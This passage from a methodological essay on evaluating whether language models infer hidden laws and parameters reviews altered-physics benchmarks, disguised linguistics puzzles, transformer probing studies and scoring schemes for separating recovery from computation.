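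This produced 108 altered laws. In the simplest of the three settings, the model chooses the inputs and sees the law's output directly. In the other two, for example, it may have to infer an altered law for the speed of sound from the time an echo takes to return. The prompt supplies the other equations, such as the one relating echo time to speed and distance. The model gets up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each. The basic version of the benchmark has no noise.

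To score a point, the submitted law must have the right form. The constant in front can differ, but the exponents must match exactly, so 2.02 doesn't count as 2. A language model compares the submitted law with the correct one, and it agreed with human judges on 98.3% of a sample of 120 pairs.

A model that only recited textbook laws would have scored zero. Of the eleven models tested in 2025, GPT-5 had the highest average, at 75.9%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65.4%. The three models without extended reasoning all scored below 10%. GPT-5 found 90% of the easy laws in the simplest setting but only 40% of the hard laws in the most complex one. On those hard laws, every model except GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below 6%.

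In tests with GPT-5-mini, a noise level of just 0.0001 reduced accuracy by 12% to 16%, and accuracy kept falling as the noise grew. The submitted laws still fit the data almost as well, but fewer of them had exactly the right form. Any test that requires an exact match on exponents will look fragile in this way, so a test with noisy data should accept a range of exponents.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (November 2026) tested three newer but smaller models on the benchmark. With a simple loop of reasoning and experiments, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 38%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 47% and Muse-Glimmer-30B 67%. A system that made each model track its hypotheses and the evidence for and against them raised these scores to 53%, 61% and 72%. The most common kind of failure for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was a claim that its own data did not support, such as a misread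 or invented result. In about a quarter of its failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

#### A world where force sets speed

Neutral names for the variables may not be enough if the rest of the description uses the language of physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) describes an altered world in everyday words instead. In real mechanics, force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push makes an object go faster and faster. In one of Zhang's worlds, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv), so a steady push gives a steady speed from the first instant, and the object stops as soon as the push ends.

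The models saw twelve observations of this kind and had to propose a small set of rules to explain them. They could not use words such as "velocity", "mass" or "friction", even to deny that the concept applied. They then had to restate the rules so that someone else could use them, predict what would happen in new situations and review their own work. Each stage ran in a fresh session that contained only the text of earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and if they disagreed too often, a person settled the disagreements.

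Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts, and six of the fifteen passed. Zhang required the rules to be concise and well organised as well as correct. GPT-5.5 had correct rules and predictions in all five attempts but failed three for redundancy or poor structure. Nine of the fifteen would have passed a test of recovery alone.

The clearest cases of a recalled law came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went back to F = ma in four of its five attempts. Its predictions were still correct in three of those four, so checking only the predictions would have missed those three.

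In a harder world, every measurable quantity, such as the swing of a pendulum or the temperature of a sealed cup, loses 1% of its value per second. No attempt passed all the stages. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right, and the other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong size. The usual mistake was to apply the 1% loss to energy, which does not appear in the observations, and then calculate the measured quantity from that. On a spring, energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so this method gives 6.1 cm for a 10 cm swing after 100 seconds, while the world's rule gives 3.7 cm. The models described the decay correctly but replaced one step of the calculation with a familiar relation.

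Banning words also has limits, because a model can express the same idea in other words. In a third world, based on Aristotle's physics, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the forbidden word "density" but described things as "heavier per equal volume". A human reader needs to check the answers for such substitutes.

#### Worlds to explore without a task

The prompts in the tests above tell the model at least that there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) omitted this hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*. They put models in a simulated room where they could push, throw or hold balls and boxes and build simple instruments such as a pendulum. Fourteen scenes each had one altered law, and a fifteenth followed ordinary physics. The prompt invited the model to explore freely for up to 100 turns without suggesting that anything was unusual.

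A run counted as a discovery only if its report correctly identified the altered law, including when and to which objects it applied, and the recorded experiments supported every claim. GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs in the altered scenes, and the other eleven models made none. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence. Nearly all of GPT-6-Astra's reports had adequate evidence, but most described only part of the law.

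In one scene, a force drives a red ball northward, and pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten time units. Both GPT-6-Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the ball start moving again by itself. GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned test, measured the delay and found the law, but Gemini 3.7 Flash continued with its plan. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%.

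These low scores are poor evidence about recovery. A model can fail because it detects nothing odd, stops early, runs a badly controlled experiment or writes an incomplete report, and only some of these failures involve a familiar law. The study's most useful contribution to a recovery test is the scene with ordinary physics. Across the models, 36% of the reports on that scene claimed an altered law that wasn't there or gave an unsupported explanation of ordinary behaviour. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, attributed a ball's longer travel on a grey tile to lower friction, although the ball had already been moving before each push. In a test where every law is altered, a model that habitually reports strange physics would seem better at detecting altered laws than it is.

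### Disguising a problem without changing its rule

Another way to prevent recall is to keep the rule and change how the problem looks. In the power-law item, a designer could multiply every x by 7. The observations would then be at x = 7, 14 and 21 and the target at 56 instead of 8, but the exponent would still be 2.3 and the answer 0.84. Having memorised the original numbers would not help a model solve the new version.

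*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and the solver has to infer the grammar and translate something new. A model that already knows the language can translate without inferring the grammar from the puzzle. Khouja and colleagues therefore replaced letters with other letters throughout each puzzle and removed the language's name.

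The swaps had to preserve the logic of each puzzle. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" has four forms, depending on the last vowel of the word: -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A swap can exchange one pair of vowels for another, but splitting a pair would destroy the pattern that the solver is meant to find. Experts listed the permitted swaps for every puzzle, and two medallists from the international olympiad confirmed that a sample could still be solved by the same steps.

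The best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles and at most 0.48 on the disguised ones. The drop tended to be larger for widely spoken languages, at least among the harder puzzles, as one would expect if knowing the language had helped. Scores also dropped on five puzzles that were not yet online, so memory of published answers can't fully explain the difference.

To find out how much models could do without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right on the originals, in some cases by translating directly into Welsh, but only 2% on the disguised versions. A designer could easily apply the same control to the power-law item by deleting the observations and still asking for y at x = 8.

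A disguise can also make the reasoning harder. For example, multiplying x by 7 removes the observation at x = 1, which gave the value of A without any calculation. Unusual strings of letters might also cause trouble for language models because they are rare in the text used to build the software that divides text into units. Khouja and colleagues tested this with one multilingual model by separating all the letters, but its scores did not improve. They also gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, who each saw either an original or a disguised version. The disguise reduced people's scores by 5.7% and reasoning models' scores on the same puzzles by 5.8%. The models' drop on those six puzzles may therefore be due as much to unfamiliar spelling as to lost knowledge. A test designer needs a similar comparison with people before attributing a drop to recall.

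Averaging scores over the disguised versions of a question can also overstate a model's ability. GPT-5 averaged 0.48, but it scored 0.29 when Khouja and colleagues counted only the version of each question on which it did worst. All the versions require the same steps, so a model that had securely found the rule should have done about equally well on each.

### The objection about prior knowledge

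Tests set in altered worlds seem to penalise models for sensible answers. Nearly all the evidence in a model's training supports the usual law of gravity, and a scientist who got one odd reading would suspect the equipment before doubting Newton's law. On this view, a model that answers with the inverse-square law is reasoning well from its training evidence, and is marked wrong because the designer invented a world with a different law.

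Enough evidence should outweigh any prior that gives the true law some probability, and Bayes' theorem shows how much is enough. Suppose a model considers the inverse-square law 99 times as probable as an inverse power law with exponent 2.3, and knows that y is 100 at x = 1. At x = 2, the two laws predict 25 and 20.31. If a reading has a typical error of 5% and comes out at 20.31, it is about 5,700 times more probable under the exponent of 2.3 (treating the error as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). This single reading changes the odds to 5,700 to 99, or about 58 to 1, in favour of 2.3.

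With a typical error of 20%, the same reading is only 1.7 times more probable if the exponent is 2.3. The odds still favour the inverse-square law, by coincidence also at about 58 to 1, so a model is right to keep using it. Nine such readings, averaging 20.31, would make 2.3 slightly more probable than the inverse-square law. Relying on a recalled law is a reasoning error only when the observations have made that law improbable, so the objection is correct about some items. A designer can identify those items by doing this calculation before the test.

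By this standard, most failures on *NewtonBench* are hard to excuse. Its basic version has no noise and allows up to 200 measurements, so measurements at two distances are enough to show that the force does not follow an inverse-square law. The objection is even weaker when a model recognises the conflict but keeps its hypothesis, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did in about a quarter of its failures. A faulty instrument or a hidden influence could still be a reasonable explanation, so the prompt should state that the readings are accurate and that the law may be unfamiliar.

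Altered laws also differ in how far they depart from the usual principles of physics. *NewtonBench* classifies 70 of its 108 as following these principles as well as real laws do, 14 as breaking a symmetry such as the equality of action and reaction, and 24 as departing further. One of the 24 makes heat transfer infinite when there is no difference in temperature. A model can reasonably take longer to accept such a law, so scores on the 70 are a fairer measure. Huang and colleagues go further and alter published laws only in ways that respect the constraints of the science. For example, they add a term to a law about how the ground shakes in an earthquake, to account for the energy that rock absorbs over distance.

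Even a fair altered law tests two abilities, finding the new rule and setting aside the familiar one. Changing the variable names in the prompt can help separate them. If a model recovers an exponent of 2.3 when the variables are "setting" and "reading" but answers 2 when they are "distance" and "force", it can do the inference and the familiar law is interfering. If it fails under both sets of names, the familiar law is probably not the main problem. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of simulated physics problems built around this idea, in which the evaluator controls how much prior knowledge the model receives.

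### A checklist of controls

- Calculate the answer that each shortcut would give from each observation, and keep the tolerance below the smallest error among them.
- Put at least one target far from every observation, and ask for another of a different kind, such as an area. Then add a redundant observation close to the target and see how much the score rises.
- Draw fresh parameters for each round of testing and keep them away from familiar values. *NewtonBench* has published all its altered laws, so future models may train on them.
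- Run the same items with neutral names and with familiar ones.
- Prepare several disguised versions of each item, check that the solver handles them all, and report the worst score as well as the average.
- Delete the observations and confirm that the score falls to the level of guessing.
- Include some items with unaltered laws, to catch models that find strange physics everywhere.
- Use the solver to check that the observations make the familiar law very improbable, and tell the model that the law may be new to it.

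## Whether accurate prediction requires the hidden parameter

The controls in the checklist block particular shortcuts, but they do not test the broader assumption that a model must have recovered the hidden parameter if its predictions stay accurate. Accurate predictions do not guarantee this, because a system can compute them directly from the observations without ever calculating the parameter.

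### Two routes to the same prediction

Suppose y is a constant multiple of x, and the observations are y = 3 at x = 1 and y = 6 at x = 2. The obvious way to predict y at x = 4 is to estimate the multiple first. The least-squares estimate is (1 × 3 + 2 × 6)/(1² + 2²) = 15/5 = 3, so the predicted value is 3 × 4 = 12.

Another way to predict y is to add up the observed y values, each multiplied by a weight that depends only on the x values. Here the weights are 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 and 4 × 2/5 = 1.6, so the prediction is 0.8 × 3 + 1.6 × 6 = 12. The two methods agree for any observations, noisy or not, because they do the same multiplications in a different order. But the weighted sum never calculates the multiple, which is the hidden parameter.

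The full Bayesian prediction doesn't require the multiple either. If the multiple has a bell-curve prior centred on zero and the readings have bell-curve noise, the centre of the posterior predictive distribution is the same weighted sum with a larger number in place of the 5 in the denominators. The distribution's spread depends only on the x values, the noise and the prior.

The power-law item can also be predicted without calculating the exponent b. Since 6 = 2 × 3, y at x = 6 equals y at 2 times y at 3, divided by y at 1, whatever the values of A and b. This gives 20.31 × 7.99/100 = 1.62, which is correct. The area seemed to require b, but it equals 100 × ln 2/(ln(100/20.31) − ln 2) = 76.9, a formula that contains only observations and known constants. Since b is ln(100/20.31)/ln 2, and both logarithms appear in the formula, there is little difference between recovering b and bypassing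 it for the area.

The posterior predictive therefore defines the correct prediction but not how to compute it. Training doesn't specify a method either, because it rewards a model only for its predictions. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the hidden variable in in-context learning as defined only implicitly and averaged out, which leaves researchers with little knowledge of it or control over it.

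### Transformers forced to estimate the parameter

The transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, is well suited to the weighted-sum route because its central operation, attention, combines inputs using weights that depend on how they relate to one another. This can lead to neighbour-based answering. In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether this route makes transformers fail on unfamiliar inputs, and whether forcing them to estimate the hidden parameter would help.

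They trained two kinds of network of comparable size from scratch. The ordinary kind was an eight-layer transformer. It received 16 to 128 observations and a query, the input whose output it had to predict, and could compare the query directly with every observation.

The other kind, which they call explicit, had two parts. A four-layer transformer read the observations and compressed them into a short list of numbers. A second network then received that list and the query, but not the observations, so the list had to contain everything from the observations that was needed for the prediction.

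The tasks included fitting lines and sums of sine waves, imitating small random neural networks and classifying points. In three others, the hidden parameter had several parts:

- In Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion puzzles used in IQ tests, it was the rule behind the pattern.
- In Alchemy, it was a set of rules for how potions change stones.
- In a set of real measurements from cells, it was the one or two genes that biologists had targeted.

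When the test questions resembled the training data, all the networks predicted accurately, with the ordinary ones slightly ahead. Mittal and colleagues then made the questions less familiar. They spread the queries three times as widely as in training for the fitting and classification tasks, and used new combinations of familiar parts for the three tasks with several parts. Both kinds of network did fairly well on classification and on the new combinations. They did much worse on the fitting tasks, and the explicit networks lost slightly more accuracy than the ordinary ones.

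The explicit networks had usually found the parameter. On most tasks, Mittal and colleagues could calculate its true value from the short list with a simple linear formula. Training the networks to make the parameter easier to read barely helped. Replacing the second network with the true rule helped much more. For line fitting, this meant converting the list into a slope and multiplying it by the query. The explicit networks then solved most of the tasks, even outside the training range. Their weakness was therefore in computation, since in line fitting they had found the slope but learned only an approximation of multiplication that failed outside the training range.

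The task with random neural networks was an exception, since the true rule did poorly there too. Mittal and colleagues suspect that the task's hidden parameter, all the weights of a network, was too hard to infer from the observations.

They also checked whether the networks used the parameter. In Alchemy, they edited the short list to encode a different set of rules, and the predictions changed accordingly. In the ordinary transformer, they searched in a similar way but found nothing they could edit with the same effect, even though its predictions were just as good. This is some evidence that the transformer bypasses the parameter, but the search may have missed a parameter spread across many parts of the network.

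A wrong answer on an input far from the observations is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to recover the parameter. This applies only partly to language models, because they have learned multiplication from far more varied material than a single fitting task.

Other small transformers do infer the parameter. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer in which the best possible prediction involves inferring the variable that the observations share. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies a task in which the hidden parameter is how strongly each earlier item influences the next. It shows how a three-layer transformer can carry out one step of a standard method for estimating those strengths. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer that was trained on oscillators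 and internally computes the matrix exponential, which a physicist would use for the same problem. Both causal and correlational tests support that conclusion.

The variety of the training tasks also affects which method a transformer learns. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions. With little variety, the transformers learned a method that worked only for functions like those in training. With more variety, they learned one that worked for all linear functions. Both methods can appear equally accurate on functions within the training range.

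### Orbits and forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, which also let people answer questions they could not answer from Kepler's geometry. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its squared error in predicting each planet's next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the planet's last position.

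#### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations to others when the data leave several open. Vafa and colleagues designed a test of it, which they call an inductive bias probe:

1. Choose the hidden state that the model should be using. For an orbit, it consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies.
2. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on that state. For the orbits, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples, each with its own random linear function of the state.
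3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and record its predictions.
5. For each pair of inputs, measure how similar the two predictions are across the copies. Compare the result with that of an oracle, a simple predictor that receives the true state.

The probe tests whether inputs with similar states receive similar predictions from one copy to the next. It doesn't score individual predictions as right or wrong, because many functions fit 100 examples.

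A simpler case is a walker on a line with five positions. From position 1, the moves "right" and "right, left, right" both lead to position 2. The experimenter labels each position 0 or 1 at random and fine-tunes a copy of the model on some sequences, each with the label of its final position. If the model keeps track of position, every copy should give these two sequences the same label, and copies should often give different labels to sequences that end in different places.

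Vafa and colleagues scored both properties on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored 0.48 for treating the same position alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. An LSTM, an older type of network, predicted legal moves just as well but scored higher on both properties, at 0.78 and 0.92.

The orbit model also did poorly. Its copies often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

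Results from the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn roughly as much of the hidden state as their prediction task needs. When Vafa and colleagues took a model trained to predict moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. What such models learn was still useful for judging which player had more tiles. After further training on that task, a transformer that had already learned to predict moves was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

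#### Five laws of gravity from one model

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the orbit model to predict the size of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression to search for a formula that fit its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which depends on the planet's mass, m₁, but not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple predictor that had the true state.

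A light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so positions alone do not determine the force on it. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only distance varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and symbolic regression again produced a formula unlike Newton's.

#### The small test of language models

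Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune three commercial language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they put the data in the prompt. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the size of the force at the rest. They told the models that a planet was orbiting the sun but called the forces "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. The formulas fitted to these predictions were simpler than those fitted to the orbit model's, though the difference in set-up may explain this.

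The test is too small to settle much, and it is not the full inductive bias probe. In the example prompt, a model could also predict the force to within about 10% at every position without a law of force, by repeating the first supplied value for all 450 positions. This is because the planet moves along a short arc, over which its distance from the sun shrinks by about 5% and the force grows by about 11%. Poor answers on such a system could come from trouble writing out 450 numbers as easily as from ignorance of gravity. The three models also date from 2025, and GPT-5 later found most of the altered laws in *NewtonBench*.

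### Disagreement over the orbit results

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal activity, to predict the force. On 50 test sets from outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values, compared with 0.05 for the model's own force predictions after full fine-tuning. A linear formula applied to the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the probe must have used something the network had computed from them.

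They blame the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning weakened the internal signals for speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, but left the signal for mass intact.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. In a simulated supernova, where the original models predicted poorly, a linear probe found almost nothing, but the predictions of a fully fine-tuned model had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. Internò and colleagues argue that the model learned the answer during fine-tuning rather than in its original training.

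Their evidence that the orbit model had learned Newton's law is weaker. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's output was an inverse-square term plus a leftover sine term. In one of the simpler candidate formulas, the force grew with distance. A probe can also detect information that a network never uses, so the high correlation shows that the model held information about the force, but not that it used the force to predict positions. This is why Mittal and colleagues edited their networks as well as reading them.

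Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point to the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many positions the model could see. The table gives the fit of a linear probe to each quantity, with 1 as a perfect fit:

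| Positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model given 100 positions represented the force less precisely but made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

An orbit evidently has more than one set of hidden parameters. The lengths of the ellipse's axes determine the planet's path, and so does the force together with a starting position and velocity. The model with the longer context had probably recovered the axis lengths rather than the force, which a Newtonian would look for. Asking where the planet will be next year cannot show which set a model has recovered, but asking how the path would change if another star passed nearby could.

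*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) found that the success of larger physics models under new conditions also varied with their training data, size and architecture, and that a single average score can hide this variation.

### Models that can state the hidden value

A model that learns to predict can sometimes also state the hidden value. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thousands of separate observations, then asked about the value behind them. The prompt contained no observations, and the models answered without a chain of thought.

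In one task, the training examples gave noisy distances from known cities to unnamed places such as "City 50337". The unnamed places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. GPT-3.5 learned to predict new distances with an average error of 283 km, and named the right city 56% of the time. It also gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The fine-tuning data never mentioned food, so the model had to combine the hidden location with information it had learned before fine-tuning.

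The other four tasks had mixed results:

| Task | Hidden value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The probability of heads | Low accuracy overall, but the probabilities the models gave distinguished a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin in 30 of 32 cases |
| Functions | A rule such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 wrote correct code for most simple rules but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Two rules, with no names | Better than the baseline, but poor |
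| Parity | Variables equal to 0 or 1, seen only through whether their sums were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values 80% probability on average |

The mixture task shows the gap between prediction and recovery most clearly. For each run, Treutlein and colleagues picked two of five functions and trained GPT-3.5 on outputs from both, without any hint that there were two. The model learned to reproduce the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly when it had to pick the right set of functions from several options.

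Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 observations in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, a setup closer to a latent-variable recovery test. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks but beat the baseline on both function tasks. It could not write out any reasoning, and GPT-4 did better in preliminary trials, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do with the same observations.

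*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a similar later result, in which models fine-tuned on insecure code described the code they write as insecure. But the mechanism may be simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many such cases fine-tuning essentially adds the same vector to the model's internal activity for every input, which steers it towards a general concept. If the city task works this way, the training examples push the model towards a concept of Paris that it already had. That would still count as recovery, but this mechanism would be unlikely to recover a value like 2.3, which corresponds to no familiar concept.

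The same process can also produce false conclusions. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models and found that they link concepts that appear together in training, whether or not one causes the other. The models generalise correctly when there is a causal connection and hallucinate when there isn't. A correct statement of the hidden value is therefore more convincing if the model also correctly states many other randomly drawn values.

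### What target accuracy can support

If an item has only one answer, the controls have ruled out the known shortcuts, and a model is right on many fresh versions, an evaluator can conclude that the model extracts from the observations whatever the target depends on. This might be the hidden parameter, an equivalent such as the factor by which y shrinks when x doubles, or a combination of observations that never isolates either. Which of these the model uses may not matter to someone who only needs more predictions of the same kind. For example, the weighted sum for y = 3x gives the correct y at every x.

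If an item asks for several kinds of target, the designer can check whether one parameter value explains all the answers. In the power-law item, an answer of 0.84 at x = 8 implies an exponent of 2.30, and so does an area of 76.9. If a model answers 0.84 but gives the area as 100, the implied exponents are 2.30 and 2.00. The model may have used the inverse-square law for the area or made an arithmetic mistake, but it did not apply one exponent correctly to both questions.

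Consistent answers are a good reason to expect the model to get related targets right, but they don't show that it calculated the exponent, because each target has a formula that uses the observations directly. Wrong answers don't show that the model failed to find the parameter, because a model can find it and then misuse it, as the explicit networks did. To locate the error, an evaluator needs separate scores for recovery and computation.

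## Scoring recovery and computation separately

A model that answers 1.03 at x = 8 in the power-law item, where the correct value is 0.84, may have inferred an exponent of 2.2 and calculated correctly from it. It may also have found 2.3 and slipped in the arithmetic. Three questions about the same item help to tell these cases apart:

1. Give the observations and ask for the exponent. This tests recovery.
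2. Give the observations and ask for y at x = 8. This is the original question.
3. State that y = 100 × x^(−2.3) and ask for y at x = 8. This tests computation.

Each question needs a fresh conversation so that one answer cannot influence another. The third question should leave out the observations, because a model given them can multiply 100 by 0.2031 three times without using the exponent.

| Parameter | Target | Target, true parameter given | Likely meaning |
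|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Recovery followed by computation, or a shortcut in a model that can also do both steps |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The model can do both steps but does not combine them |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Computation is the weak step |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Recovery is the weak step |
| Wrong | Right | Right | A shortcut, or the parameter in another form, such as 0.2031 |
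| Wrong | Right | Wrong | A shortcut or luck |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model finds the target more easily from the observations than from the parameter |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both steps are weak, or the model misunderstood the item |

A model can fail only the third question because cubing 0.2031 by hand is easier than raising 8 to the power of −2.3.

A single attempt at each question is noisy, so comparing success rates over many items is better. Suppose a model gives the right exponent on 80% of items, and the right target on 90% when the prompt supplies the exponent. Both steps then succeed on 70% to 80% of items, depending on how much the failures overlap. If the model gets 90% of the original questions right, it must be answering some of them without being able to state the exponent, much as GPT-4o in *MIRAGE* transformed lists whose rule it could not state. If it gets 50%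 right, it often fails to combine two steps it can do separately.

If a model gives a wrong parameter but correctly computes the target from it, its mistake was in recovery. School examiners apply the same principle when they give marks for correct working that follows an earlier error.

### Scores for numbers, probabilities and laws

A single number is usually scored by its absolute or percentage error. The tolerances for the parameter and the target have to match. An exponent of 2.29 is only 0.4% too low, but it gives 0.855 at x = 8, which is 2.1% too high. If the designer allowed 1% on both, a model that gave these two answers would pass on recovery and fail on the target, and would seem unable to combine the steps. An error of δ in the exponent changes y by a factor of x^δ, so a 1% tolerance on y at x = 8 corresponds to a tolerance of about ±0.005 on the exponent.

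When the answer is a set of probabilities, a common score is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Here p(i) and q(i) are the probabilities that the model and the ideal reasoner give to outcome i. The distance is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no outcome in common. For the bookbag with 7 to 3 odds and a cautious subject, it works out as follows:

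- Ideal: red bag 0.7, blue bag 0.3. Subject: red bag 0.6, blue bag 0.4.
- TVD = ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

For the colour of the next chip, the ideal probability of red is 0.58 and the subject's is 0.54, so the distance is 0.04. This is smaller than the distance for the type of bag because both types contain chips of both colours. In general, if a predictor correctly computes the target from its own beliefs about the hidden parameter, its distance from the ideal cannot be larger for the target than for the parameter. A larger distance for the target therefore means that the predictor did not compute the target correctly from its beliefs.

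Total variation distance can also favour vague answers. Suppose the ideal probabilities for a film rating of one to five stars are 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.20. A model that gives every rating a probability of 0.2 has a distance of 0.25. A model that gives four stars, the most probable rating, a probability of 1 has a distance of 0.60. The order reverses if the score is the error in the average rating. The ideal average is 3.6, so the first model is off by 0.6 stars and the second by 0.4. An evaluator who reports both scores can see whether a model has the rating wrong or only gives it too much probability.

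A law needs a different score, because two formulas can look different and be equivalent, or look similar and behave differently. A functional distance compares what the laws predict over a fixed set of inputs. For power laws, a convenient version is

d = √(average of (ln f(x) − ln g(x))²)

where f is the stated law and g the true one. Logarithms stop the large values near x = 1 from dominating. If the model states 100 × x^(−2), the logarithms differ by 0.3 × ln x, which is 0.21, 0.42 and 0.62 at x = 2, 4 and 8. The distance is 0.45, so the laws typically disagree by a factor of about 1.6. The choice of inputs matters a great deal, since between x = 1 and x = 1.1 the same two laws are never more than 3% apart.

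### User types and film ratings

In *BayesBench*, Samanta and colleagues ask models after each new piece of evidence for both a hidden quantity and a prediction that depends on it. They tested seven open models from the LLaMA 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. The models chose between lettered options, and the score used the probability the model gave each letter. Since models can favour a letter whatever it stands for, the researchers repeated each question until every option had appeared once under every letter, then averaged the results.

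The simplest task is to predict flips of a coin with an unknown bias. If all biases are equally likely at first, the ideal probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads in n flips, is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so three heads in four flips give 4/6 = 0.67. The models received 100 flips from coins that came up heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Larger models gave more distinct probabilities for the different coins, but these were often too extreme, close to 0 or 1. The probabilities from smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5.

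The coin task can't separate recovery from computation, because the probability of heads on the next flip equals the average estimate of the bias. It does show how much presentation can affect a score. Qwen 3B's average error was 0.26 when each flip came in its own message, 0.15 when flips came in batches of ten, and 0.18 when all 100 came at once.

The recommender task separates the two steps. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to define four types of user with different tastes. The prompt gave each type's share of users and its average rating for each of 50 films, with the titles and genres replaced by labels such as "Item 14". The model then saw a new user's ratings one at a time. It had to say which type the user was and how the user would rate one further film. This table gives the average total variation distance from the ideal reasoner, multiplied by 100:

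| Model | User's type | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| LLaMA 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |
| LLaMA 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |

The distance for the type fell from 61.4 to 45.4 between LLaMA 3B and LLaMA 70B, but the distance for the rating rose from 28.1 to 53.0. Samanta and colleagues conclude that inferring the hidden type better does not reliably improve predictions. In the three largest models, the distance is greater for the rating than for the type, so errors in inferring the type can't fully explain the errors in the rating.

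Besides poor computation, the models' errors could also reflect a lack of information that the ideal reasoner had. It knew how often each type gave each film one, two, three, four or five stars, while the models saw only averages. The prompt also left the target film out of the lists to stop models from looking up the answer. Even a model that was certain of the right type would have had to estimate the rating from films with similar features, a second inference problem that it could fail despite perfect arithmetic.

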